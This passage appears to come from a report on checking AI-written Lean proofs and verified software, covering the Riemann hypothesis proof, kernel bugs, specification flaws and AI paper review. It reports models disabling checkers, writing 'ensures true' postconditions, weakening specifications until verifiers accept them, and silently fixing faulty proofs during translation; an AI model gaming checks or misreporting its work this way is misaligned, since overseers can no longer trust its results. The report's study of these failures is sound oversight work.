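The kernel protects readers from the first change, because a false statement has no valid proof. Buzzard gives a similar example, a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude 0, which is a natural number in Lean. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false and cannot be proved. The last two changes in the table are more dangerous, because someone could prove either of the resulting statements and call it the Riemann hypothesis.

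Experts had done this reading for the real statement well before Alpöge's proof appeared. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, including the statement of the hypothesis. They also used this theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes. That is a useful test of the definitions, because a badly wrong one would probably have made a known theorem impossible to prove. The statement was written more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make that proof work.

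### Compiling the code and matching the theorem

Compiling a very large Lean proof takes unusual hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The arrangement was sensible, but it made an outside checker depend on the company whose work he was checking.

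Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and obtained the same output file. One of them, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, gives a detailed log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files had compiled without errors by late afternoon on the day of the announcement. He also compared the Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, which rules out a doctored library.

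Compilation alone is weak evidence if the author might be dishonest. According to Lean's reference manual, a Lean file can run any program while it compiles. A malicious file could compromise the machine or change how Lean interprets the theorem. The checkers therefore exported the finished proof to a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes and ran their later tests on that. The exported file contains only definitions, statements and proof terms, so it has no programs to run.

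Sutherland then listed the axioms and found only Lean's three standard ones. An extra axiom would not necessarily have invalidated the proof, since it might stand for an earlier result that is too hard to formalise. But in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users, Jason Rute estimates that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also warns that an AI system can easily make a proof look better than it is, for example by putting contradictory assumptions before the theorem, though he thought this was rare at the time. In December 2025 another user, Nehal Patel, posted examples of AI solutions that compiled without gaps but failed SafeVerify, a tool that compares a solution with the original problem (Zulip Chat Archive (2025)). Some of these failures may be harmless formatting differences, so a person has to check them.

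To rule this out for the Riemann proof, members of the community wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, one of them Lean's comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

### Independent checkers and faults in kernels

The last of Buzzard's questions became more pressing during 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel for many years, until AI models became good at looking for them. A short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel, its other checkers and other proof assistants. Lean's developers fixed the bugs and made the false Collatz proof of July a permanent test for checkers.

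That episode also showed that a second checker is useful only if it is independent of the first. According to de Moura, the check missing from the official kernel was also missing from lean4lean, because lean4lean's code for that part was ported from the kernel. Chris Bailey's nanoda, written independently in another programming language, had the check.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four extra kernels now included in Lean and a command that runs them all. One of them, con-leche, comes with a machine-checked proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so its algorithm cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The compiler could still introduce an error when it compiles con-leche, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used a verification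 tool to show that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed.

This is slightly circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's own consistency proof, and a kernel bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through. But a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would then also have had to exploit the resulting weakness in con-leche and get past nanoda, and it is hard to see how that could happen by accident.

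| Checker | Origin | Result for the Riemann proof on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Lean's developers | Accepted every file |
| nanoda | Written separately by Bailey | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, newest version | Written by Claude, proved consistent | Accepted in just over three minutes |
| lean4lean | Partly a port of the official kernel | Accepted every file, five of them after Sutherland raised a time limit |
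| con-leche and con-ron, released versions | As above | No verdict, because they did not support one type of definition |

The missing verdicts in the last row do not mean that those checkers rejected the proof, and con-ron was among the checkers that had accepted it by the time the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks on his university's servers and published the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also searched the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, and all his checks passed. He wrote an explanation of why the formal statements have their intended meaning.

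Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming agent from the company whose model had found the proof. This is less of a concern because fixed programs produce the verdicts and anyone can repeat the runs from the published files. Without those files and the people who repeated the work, outsiders would have had only Claude's report on its own proof.

Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The DeepSeek proofs mentioned earlier do not necessarily contradict this, since a model can find a bug by chance in training without trying to cheat. Whoever decides whether to accept a proof needs the same independent checks whether or not the exploit was deliberate.

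### The shorter proof

On 25 November Luke Sernau posted a much shorter version, produced with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. It proves the same five theorems (the Riemann hypothesis and four related results) in about 76,000 lines, or about 300,000 in an edition meant to be more readable. Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day. Six kernels accepted it, and comparator confirmed the statements in a five-hour run. Rubinstein ran comparator outside its isolated environment, which his servers did not allow, but Sutherland's runs inside it gave the same result.

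At ten lines a minute, the original would take about 14 years of full-time reading and the compact edition about three weeks. That pace is optimistic for dense mathematics, and reading code is different from understanding an argument. Still, a person could conceivably study the whole proof in its compact form.

However, it adds very little certainty because the first version had already passed. Mathematicians lack an explanation. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims. It proves none of these claims outright, and for some steps it takes the result from Lean.

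Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without Lean. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. But when someone reports a problem in a written proof, people still have to discuss whether it is real and whether the author can repair it. Alpöge's proof was hundreds of times longer, yet people could settle its validity in a day.

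### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

"Checked in Lean" usually means less than it did for the Riemann hypothesis. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) because of a sign error. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but according to Xena, none of the three withdrawn ones did.

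A complete Lean formalisation of those papers would probably have prevented the error, but the withdrawals are weak evidence about the collection as a whole. If errors were equally common with and without code, three unrelated withdrawals would all fall in the group without code about 17% of the time. If the three papers shared one mistake, the chance would be about 55%.

A paper can also come with Lean code that doesn't check its main theorem. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is one of the paper's corollaries, which Buzzard considers impressive in its own right. A reader who saw the paper alongside a successful Lean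 check could easily assume that the check covered the conjecture.

The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted a proof of one, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The papers also claim, among other things, that there are infinitely many counterexamples. Lean's check covers the single counterexample, which is the historic result, but not the broader claims.

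### When the written proof differs from the Lean proof

Even when Lean has checked the main theorem, the accompanying paper can contain errors. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came with a paper and Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the paper and the code contain different arguments. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but take no position on whether the paper's argument is correct.

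A model asked to translate a faulty proof into Lean can correct the error without telling the user. Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof about the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model silently replaced the factorisation with the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, so a user who looked only at the verdict would have thought that the original proof was right.

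This happens because the test accepts any valid proof of the theorem. If the written argument has a mistake, a language model can pass the test only by departing from that argument. zkSecurity's language models similarly changed the Orchard model to get past an obstacle. That change narrowed what the theorem covered, but here the theorem stays the same and only the explanation becomes unreliable.

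One lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. The paper bounds m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean version needs m + 5. Both proofs sum infinitely many terms, which shrink like 1/k³ in the paper and 1/k⁴ in Lean. In two dimensions such a sum is finite whenever the exponent is above 2, so both approaches look workable. The extra derivative isn't a problem for the main theorem, because the functions involved have infinitely many derivatives. But someone who cited the paper's stronger bound in later work would be relying on a claim that Lean did not check.

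Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in an estimate involving pressure, where the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Confirming the differences by hand was slow. GPT-6 Astra described each one in just over three minutes, although the prompts specified which passage to examine.

They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the general problem is harder than the halting problem, a standard example of a problem that computers cannot solve. This rules out a perfect automatic translator. Little follows about ordinary papers, because a problem can be unsolvable in general and still be easy in nearly every case people care about. Their practical advice, that reviewers should examine the written proof as carefully as any other, does not depend on this result.

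### Statements that are hard to read

The Riemann hypothesis is close to ideal for this kind of oversight, because Mathlib already had everything needed to state it. Other famous results need far more:

| Result | Lean proof | Lean code needed to state it, beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines, later 76,000 | None |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Produced by an AI system | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
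| Hodge conjecture | None | More than 10,000 lines |

The classification theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures that describe symmetry. Axiom Math, which is not the company that develops OpenVM, announced an AI-written proof of it in 2026. Most of the 26 exceptional groups on the list are not yet in Mathlib, so AI wrote their definitions too. Xena's author has met nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully, and he considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

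That reasoning works well for some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. The reasoning does not work for a definition that is too broad. If one entry accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial to prove. A loose definition resembles a missing constraint in a circuit, because both allow cases that should be excluded without causing a failure.

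Even the two-line Riemann statement depends on a lot of earlier work. Sutherland's file of the five theorem statements, with everything they need from Mathlib, contains 51,692 definitions and results, about 3.5% of the number in the full proof. Nobody reread them all in November. Mathematicians trust them because people reviewed them as they entered the library and because other work uses them constantly. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*), so a mistake in a basic definition has many chances to cause visible problems.

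AI has made proofs grow much faster than this shared foundation. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has some 500,000 lines. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem reached 13 million lines in 11 days. If a theorem has a short statement in familiar terms, the extra length adds only computing time, but if the theorem needs new definitions, people still have to read those at human speed.

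A payment circuit has almost none of the advantages of a famous conjecture. To state that nobody can counterfeit coins in Zcash, someone has to define notes, commitments, nullifiers and the permitted inputs of every component, and then choose the cryptographic assumptions. Few people outside the project use these definitions, and there are no long-established theorems to test them against. The Lean model also has to match the running code. Someone who finds a way to forge coins may keep it secret, whereas someone who finds a fault in a published theorem has good reason to announce it.

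Most AI-written mathematics lies in between. The Lean project's timeline lists a problem posed by Paul Erdős and resolved in October 2025 with a "vibe-coded" proof, meaning that an AI system wrote the code with little human inspection. Such results usually attract few expert readers. Dozens of people were checking the Riemann proof within a day, but when Buzzard wrote about OpenAI's manuscripts five weeks after their release, nobody had systematically run the basic tests on many of them.

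## AI-written programs with proofs of correctness

A verified program comes with a machine-checked proof that it does what its specification requires. If AI writes both the program and the proof, a company can in principle run software that nobody has read and still have good reason to trust it. But that trust depends on the specification being right, and specifications rarely get the attention that mathematicians gave to the Riemann hypothesis. A specification is usually new, covers a single program, and has few readers.

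### A specification for sorting

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) divides a verified program into a specification, code and a proof. The specification gives the input and output types, the conditions that must hold before the program runs (preconditions) and those that must hold afterwards (postconditions). The proof shows that the code makes the postconditions true whenever the preconditions hold.

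Researchers mostly test AI on this task in the languages Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny has a built-in verifier, and Verus adds a similar one to Rust. Both pass the logical steps to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds hints where the solver cannot prove a step. Lean instead uses tactics to build proofs and a kernel to check them.

Here is a sorting routine in Dafny, with its postcondition after the word `ensures`:

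```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition is that no element of the output b is larger than an element after it. The code ignores its input and returns an empty list. Nothing in an empty list can be out of order, so Dafny accepts the program. One more line repairs the specification:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
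```

A multiset records which values a list contains and how often each occurs, so the output must now have the same elements as the input. An ordinary set ignores repetition, so a line that compared sets would let the program drop duplicates. For the input 3, 1, 3, the possible conditions give these results:

| Output | In order | Same set of values | Same elements, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
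| Empty | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dafny rejects the original code under the repaired specification, so the author needs a real sorting algorithm and a proof. One such algorithm takes the elements one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a fact that remains true after every step. The invariant for this algorithm is that the first k elements are in order and the whole list has the same elements as the input. It is true at the start, when k is 0, and each step increases k by 1. When k reaches the length of the list, the invariant implies both postconditions. Bursuc and colleagues found that models write the code easily but have more trouble with invariants and other parts of the proof.

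Preconditions can also make a specification too weak. If the routine had to work only for lists with at most one element, returning the input unchanged would be correct. The "n + 1" in the Lean model of Zcash's hash function had a similar effect.

### Scores when people supply the specification

Bursuc and colleagues use the word "vericoding" for writing code and a proof to match a given specification. In 2025 they tested nine models, allowing each five attempts at most tasks. Their headline figures count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, so they are well above the score of any single model:

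| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. The scores are also a poor way to compare the languages because the sets of tasks differ. *AlgoVeri*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, allows a fairer comparison with a benchmark of 77 classical algorithms that have identical requirements in all three languages.

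Results from 2026 depend heavily on how researchers run the models. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), 423 of the Lean tasks were rerun with the models' extended reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.4 did best, solving 24.6%. GPT-5 had solved about 22% of the same tasks in 2025, by Bursuc and colleagues' figures, which suggests little progress. But *WybeCoder* (2026) reports a rise from 15% to 55%, at small computing budgets, on the 189 Lean tasks of *VERINA* (2025). Its agents combine an automatic solver with interactive proof, and kept improving as the budget grew.

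An easier task is to add the missing proof hints to an existing Dafny program. The best score on one standard set of 782 programs rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025. *AxDafny* (2026) therefore introduces a harder set based on programming contests, on which repeated attempts did substantially better than a single attempt by GPT-5.5. All these runs predate the models of autumn 2026, and AI has now written Lean proofs millions of lines long, so the scores very probably understate what the best models can do.

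A high score also does not mean that the programs do what someone wanted. Bursuc and colleagues read a random sample of successful solutions, five for each language and source of tasks. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that language models had translated badly from another language, so nearly a quarter of the sampled solutions solved a different problem from the intended one. In these cases the models gave trivial solutions that the specifications allowed, which is not cheating. Similarly, a sorting program can return an empty list if its specification only requires the output to be in order.

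In some attempts, models tried to cheat by switching off the checker or replacing a postcondition with `ensures true`, which any program satisfies. The researchers' scripts rejected these solutions. A subtler problem is leakage, in which a specification already contains a usable algorithm and the model copies it. WybeCoder reduced leakage by using a language model to judge whether the solution was a genuine step-by-step program.

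As an independent check, AxDafny's developers compiled their verified programs into Python and ran the contests' original tests on them. These tests cannot prove a program correct, but they can expose a specification that omits part of the problem, because the people who wrote them worked from the problem rather than the specification.

### When the model also writes the specification

The CLEVER benchmark is harder because the model must also write the specification. It must prove that its specification is equivalent to a reference one, then write a program and prove that the program is correct. The best early system, built on Claude 3.7, completed one of 161 problems. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a failure in such a test could come from the specification, the program or the proof. The other 160 specifications were therefore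 not necessarily wrong.

Most real projects have no reference specification to compare a generated one against. If the only test is whether the verifier accepts the result, the easiest way to pass is to write a weaker specification. *Path2Spec* (2026) describes this behaviour in SpecGen, an earlier tool that uses a language model to write specifications for existing code. When the model could not get a correct specification accepted, it tended to weaken or drop conditions until the verifier accepted what was left. A large fraction of SpecGen's verified specifications had no postcondition or only `ensures true`. A simple version of Path2Spec's method, which asks for conditions on one path through the code at a time, produced no specifications of this kind.

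Counting empty specifications misses those that contain a condition too weak to be useful. Researchers can detect weak specifications by making small changes to a correct program and testing whether the specification rejects the altered versions. For example, a specification that requires only that the output be in order would still accept a sorting program altered to return an empty list.

*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) applies this test to assertions, which are conditions placed inside a program. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, scored 0.63 for writing assertions that hold when the program is correct, but only 0.26 for writing ones that reject altered programs. A typical weak assertion was that a list's length is at least zero. Newer models presumably do better, but the gap shows why a count of accepted specifications can be misleading.

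A model can also silently change the original program to fit the specification it wrote, and *Spec-Harness* (2026) warns that existing tools do not check for this. Its own method measures preconditions and postconditions separately, because a precondition can be too strong and exclude inputs the program must handle, while a postcondition can be too weak and accept wrong outputs.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes reporting separately whether the verifier accepts a program, whether the program's conditions refer to a specification defined outside it, and whether that specification expresses what people intended. A tool can check the first two, but checking the third requires another source of information, such as tests, a reference specification or a knowledgeable reader.

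### Where flaws in verified software lay

The following flaws all come from projects that their developers, or others, had described as formally verified:

| Location | Software | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Code outside the proofs | lean-zip, a compression library | The archive reader trusts a file's stated size and can crash |
| Code outside the proofs | hpke-rs, an encryption library | A message counter can return to zero, which breaks the encryption |
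| Trusted runtime | Lean | A very large request for memory can produce a buffer that is too small |
| Specification | libcrux, a cryptography library | Two formulas differ from the published standard |
| Specification | SP1, a zkVM | Theorems for four load instructions describe loading a single byte |
| Proof | SP1 | The theorem for one instruction has contradictory assumptions |
| Proof | libcrux | The standard build never checked a false lemma |

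Code that proofs cover has a good record. In 2011, researchers tested C compilers with random programs and found bugs in the unverified front end of the CompCert compiler, but none in its verified optimisations.

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports a similar pattern in HACL*, a verified cryptography library that Firefox and Linux use. The library has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified sources and only 1,800 lines of unverified C that connects it to different platforms. Over nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified C.

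In at least one comparable test of AI-written code, ten AI agents built lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so lean-zip's further proofs about the compression format matter.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author removed the theorems and documentation and asked a Claude agent to attack the code. The agent did not know the program was verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with more than 105 million executions in all, and found no memory errors in the verified code. The only flaws it found were in the archive reader and in Lean's runtime.

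This is impressive for code that no person wrote, but it is stronger evidence for Lean as a programming language than for the proofs. The fuzzers mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems. A test of the theorems' value would compare lean-zip's output with another compression program's and look for wrong results.

### The dispute over libcrux

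Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library that implements the new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. In early February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer at the audit firm Symbolic Software, published several vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen, replied on 12 February that bugs tend to appear in unverified components, and that nobody had yet found one in libcrux's verified code. He added that Cryspen was revising its documentation to describe its guarantees more precisely.

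Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs, appeared the same day and described three errors in the specifications and proofs. The simplest error concerns ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging secret keys. ML-KEM shrinks numbers to a few bits and later expands them. To expand a number stored in d bits, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually round by adding half the divisor before dividing, then dropping the remainder.

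The specification added 1,664 instead. That is half of 3,329, and would have been correct for the opposite operation, which divides by 3,329. For a one-bit value of 0, the specification gives (0 + 1,664)/2 = 832, while the standard gives 0. At 11 bits the two formulas agree on about 69% of inputs, including 0, so Symbolic Software exaggerates when it writes that they disagree on every input for all the bit lengths in use.

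Libcrux's actual code used the correct formula, so the error did not affect users. The second error was in the encryption specification, which omitted a conversion that the code performed correctly. The third was a lemma that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in one bit.

A completed proof would have exposed all of these, because correct code cannot match a wrong formula and a false lemma has no valid proof. However, the build system skipped slow modules by default and accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software found no automated run that enabled the full check. Cryspen's status page still listed the module containing the false lemma as verified. Bhargavan's article states that all the code must pass verification before Cryspen accepts any change, which is hard to reconcile with these settings.

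Bhargavan's statement about the code was therefore defensible, since the specification errors had not made the program wrong. But a user who read "verified" would have assumed that someone had run the proofs. Symbolic Software sells audits, and it wrote in anger after Cryspen had blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. Its main findings are still easy to check because it identifies the files and lines involved. In its own advisory, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, Cryspen credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems it fixed.

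By June, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) had listed thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. One was an incorrect description of a multiplication operation. Cryspen had used this description as an axiom, so the proofs that relied on it were unsound.

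The ML-KEM errors would be more dangerous in an AI-written program. Cryspen's engineers had written correct code from the published standard, so running the proof would have revealed that the code and the specification disagreed. A model that writes code directly from a faulty specification would reproduce the fault, and the proof would succeed even though the program was wrong.

### Sixty-two claimed instructions

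The other case that Kolozyan and colleagues cite when they warn about vague verification claims is SP1's announcement of October 2025, discussed earlier. Of the 62 processor instructions that it listed as verified, Gunton found complete and correct proofs for 51:

| Type of instruction | Claimed | Complete and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 |
| Jumps, branches and related instructions | 10 | 7 |
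| Memory | 11 | 4 |

Three of the missing instructions had no theorem. Six of the seven that load data from memory had unfinished proofs, and four of those six also had the wrong specification. The theorem for the missing arithmetic instruction, which compares a register with a constant, was vacuous because a copying error had left it with two contradictory assumptions, that a certain value was 0 and that it was 1.

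An AI-assisted audit found the vacuous theorem and the wrong specifications. Alex Hicks had an agent list each theorem's conclusion and assumptions and compare them with the official description of the processor. Once someone corrected the copying error, the intended theorem was easy to prove, so the circuit had been correct. The vacuous theorem still mattered, because a later change could have broken the instruction without causing any proof to fail.

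### One reader and a kernel

*Btc-verified* (2026), by a developer known as ProofOfKeags, describes an attempt to define Bitcoin's rules in Lean. AI wrote all the code. ProofOfKeags is a software engineer, not a verification specialist, but reports having looked at every line and guided the decisions throughout. The proofs are hard to read, so ProofOfKeags relies on Lean's kernel to check them.

The first result concerns the Merkle root, a single hash that stands for all the transactions in a block. Bitcoin hashes the transactions in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. If a row has an odd number of entries, Bitcoin repeats the last one. The lists a, b, c and a, b, c, c therefore have the same root, although the second contains transaction c twice. Bitcoin Core, the program that most of the network runs, has a check that rejects such repetition.

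The Lean project defines a simple way to compute the root and proves that a more memory-efficient algorithm, modelled on Bitcoin Core's, always gives the same answer. It then proves that if two different trees pass the check and have the same root, they reveal a collision in the hash function SHA-256.

A reader of this theorem has to understand the definitions of a tree, the root and the check, but does not need to follow the proof. This division of work is sensible, but looking at a line is much easier than confirming that it is right, and the post does not mention a second reviewer. ProofOfKeags also warns that the project cannot guarantee anything about Bitcoin Core, whose C++ code is separate. In practice that code defines Bitcoin's rules, so if the Lean version differs from it, the Lean version is wrong.

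### A shorter text with few readers

Supporters of verification argue that it lets people review a much shorter text. The developers of Lean (2026) give the example of SampCert, which adds carefully chosen random noise to protect personal data in an Amazon service. Lean's kernel checks its more than 12,000 lines of proofs, so a reviewer doesn't have to. The reviewer still has to trust the tool that converts the Lean program into the code Amazon runs.

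Sceptics reply that the remaining text is where errors do the most damage, and that the word "verified" discourages people from reading it. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns people who expect formal methods to keep AI reasoning honest that formal code can be as sloppy as any other code. The libcrux errors support the sceptics. Bhargavan, an expert in the field, introduced both specification errors in August 2024, and they survived in a public file for about 18 months. The remaining text can also be long, as with the 26,000 lines behind the proofs for Signal's library.

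Nethermind's *Formally Verifying the Security Properties of INTMAX2* (2025) describes an older project, in which engineers spent 14 weeks formalising a blockchain payment protocol. They needed seven weeks to write the definitions in Lean, two to formalise the existing proofs and the rest to fill in steps that the protocol's paper had skipped. AI could now shorten the proof work dramatically. It could also draft the definitions, but someone would still have to compare them with the paper. Nethermind's engineers kept their definitions close to the paper's wording and notation so that a person could do this by eye.

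HACL*'s users still found bugs, but mostly in about 1% of the code, which leaves much less to test and review. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that verification merely moves errors from one place to another. The advantage of having less to review is lost if nobody examines that code or runs the proofs. Kolozyan and colleagues recommend that the people who design a protocol and those who assess its security share responsibility for the specification, and that projects record which parts AI generated and who reviewed them.

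Reviewers can also test a specification before anyone writes a proof. They can try it on simple inputs, or check whether it accepts a deliberately useless program. An input of 0 exposes the rounding error in libcrux, and a program that always returns the empty list exposes the weak sorting specification. Neither test requires knowing how the proof works.

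## How well AI models review proofs and research

Most mathematical papers and research reports have no mechanical checker, and someone must also judge whether a specification expresses what people wanted. When overseers have more of this material than they can read, they may ask an AI model to review it. Models have found serious errors this way but have done poorly when tested on judging which research is worth doing.

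### A fatal gap in a cryptography paper

A SNARG (succinct non-interactive argument) is a very short proof that a statement is true, similar to a zero-knowledge proof except that it need not hide anything. Cryptographers want to base SNARGs on learning with errors, a mathematical problem that they believe even quantum computers cannot solve. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev announced a SNARG based on this problem in the preprint "SNARGs for NP from LWE". It would have covered every statement whose solution a computer can check quickly. Earlier constructions needed idealised hash functions, assumptions that are hard to test, or machinery too complex to use.

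Researchers at Google gave the preprint to a language model. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a collection of case studies, describes the test in a chapter by Guan, Yogev and David Woodruff. The prompt told the model to write a review that only identified errors and suggested improvements, then to criticise that review by verifying each derivation and looking for problems that the review had invented. The model revised the review, criticised it again and produced a final version. It had to tag every gap or unproved assumption, and could call a proof complete only if it had verified every step.

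The final review identified a problem with the paper's "shadows", which are short digests of a much longer proof. The definition required two valid proofs that agree on the part under inspection to have the same shadow for every choice of the random numbers used to compute it, but the construction achieved this only for most choices. If 999 of 1,000 possible random values gave matching shadows, a value picked at random would almost always be safe, but a dishonest prover could search for the one exception. The security argument depended on there being no exceptions, so it did not rule out proofs of false statements.

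Two cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, then independently reviewed the paper and the model's criticism and confirmed that the gap was fatal to the main theorem. Guan and Yogev agreed. According to zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, Guan announced the error a few days after the paper appeared and said that the authors did not know how to fix it. They added a note to the paper, withdrew the main claim and kept some of the other results.

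The error was certainly real, since the people with most reason to defend the paper helped write the account of its failure. How much the repeated self-criticism helped to find it is less clear. According to the chapter, simple requests to check a proof often produce superficial reviews or invented errors, but it gives no result for such a request on this paper. zkSecurity points out that Google has not published the exact model or the full instructions about rigour, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

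Language models are also well suited to finding this kind of flaw. The definition and the construction were in the same section of the paper, and the model had to detect that one was weaker than the other. zkSecurity's AI auditor was similarly good at comparing a specification with its implementation.

### Missed errors and false alarms

One success does not show how often a reviewer misses an error or objects to a sound proof. Jain and Jin noted that the model had also raised less relevant issues, and zkSecurity could not tell whether any of these were false alarms. These error rates matter because Google has used the same approach to give preliminary feedback to authors submitting papers to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference. zkSecurity expects conferences to receive more AI-assisted papers than people have time to verify, and suggests AI review as a possible response.

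Whether that would work depends on both kinds of mistake. As an illustration with invented rates, take 1,000 papers of which 100 have a fatal error, and a reviewer that detects 60% of the flawed papers but also objects to 20% of the sound ones:

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound papers | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All papers | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

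This reviewer would be quite useful for giving authors private advice. Sixty teams would learn of a fatal error before publication, while 180 would lose some time answering a mistaken objection. It would work very badly as an automatic filter, because it would reject three sound papers for every flawed one it caught and still let 40 flawed papers through.

A single accuracy figure hides this difference. The reviewer in the table judges 780 of the 1,000 papers correctly, or 78%, while a program that accepted every paper would judge 900 correctly, or 90%. A benchmark for AI reviewers of proofs therefore has to report false acceptances and false rejections separately. A conference also needs an estimate of how many submissions are flawed.

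### Choosing between research proposals

Research proposals are harder to judge than proofs, which are either correct or not, because people may not learn which proposal was better until long after they have chosen. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

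The researchers often disagreed. Baig and colleagues estimated agreement by comparing one pair's preferences with those of the other pair, which had not taken part in the same discussion:

| Preferences included | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, strong confidence only | 68% |
| As above, with scores at least two points apart (the final benchmark) | 77% |

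The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of them. Two other strong models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near the 50% that guessing would give. Almost all the models tested were within two standard deviations of 50%.

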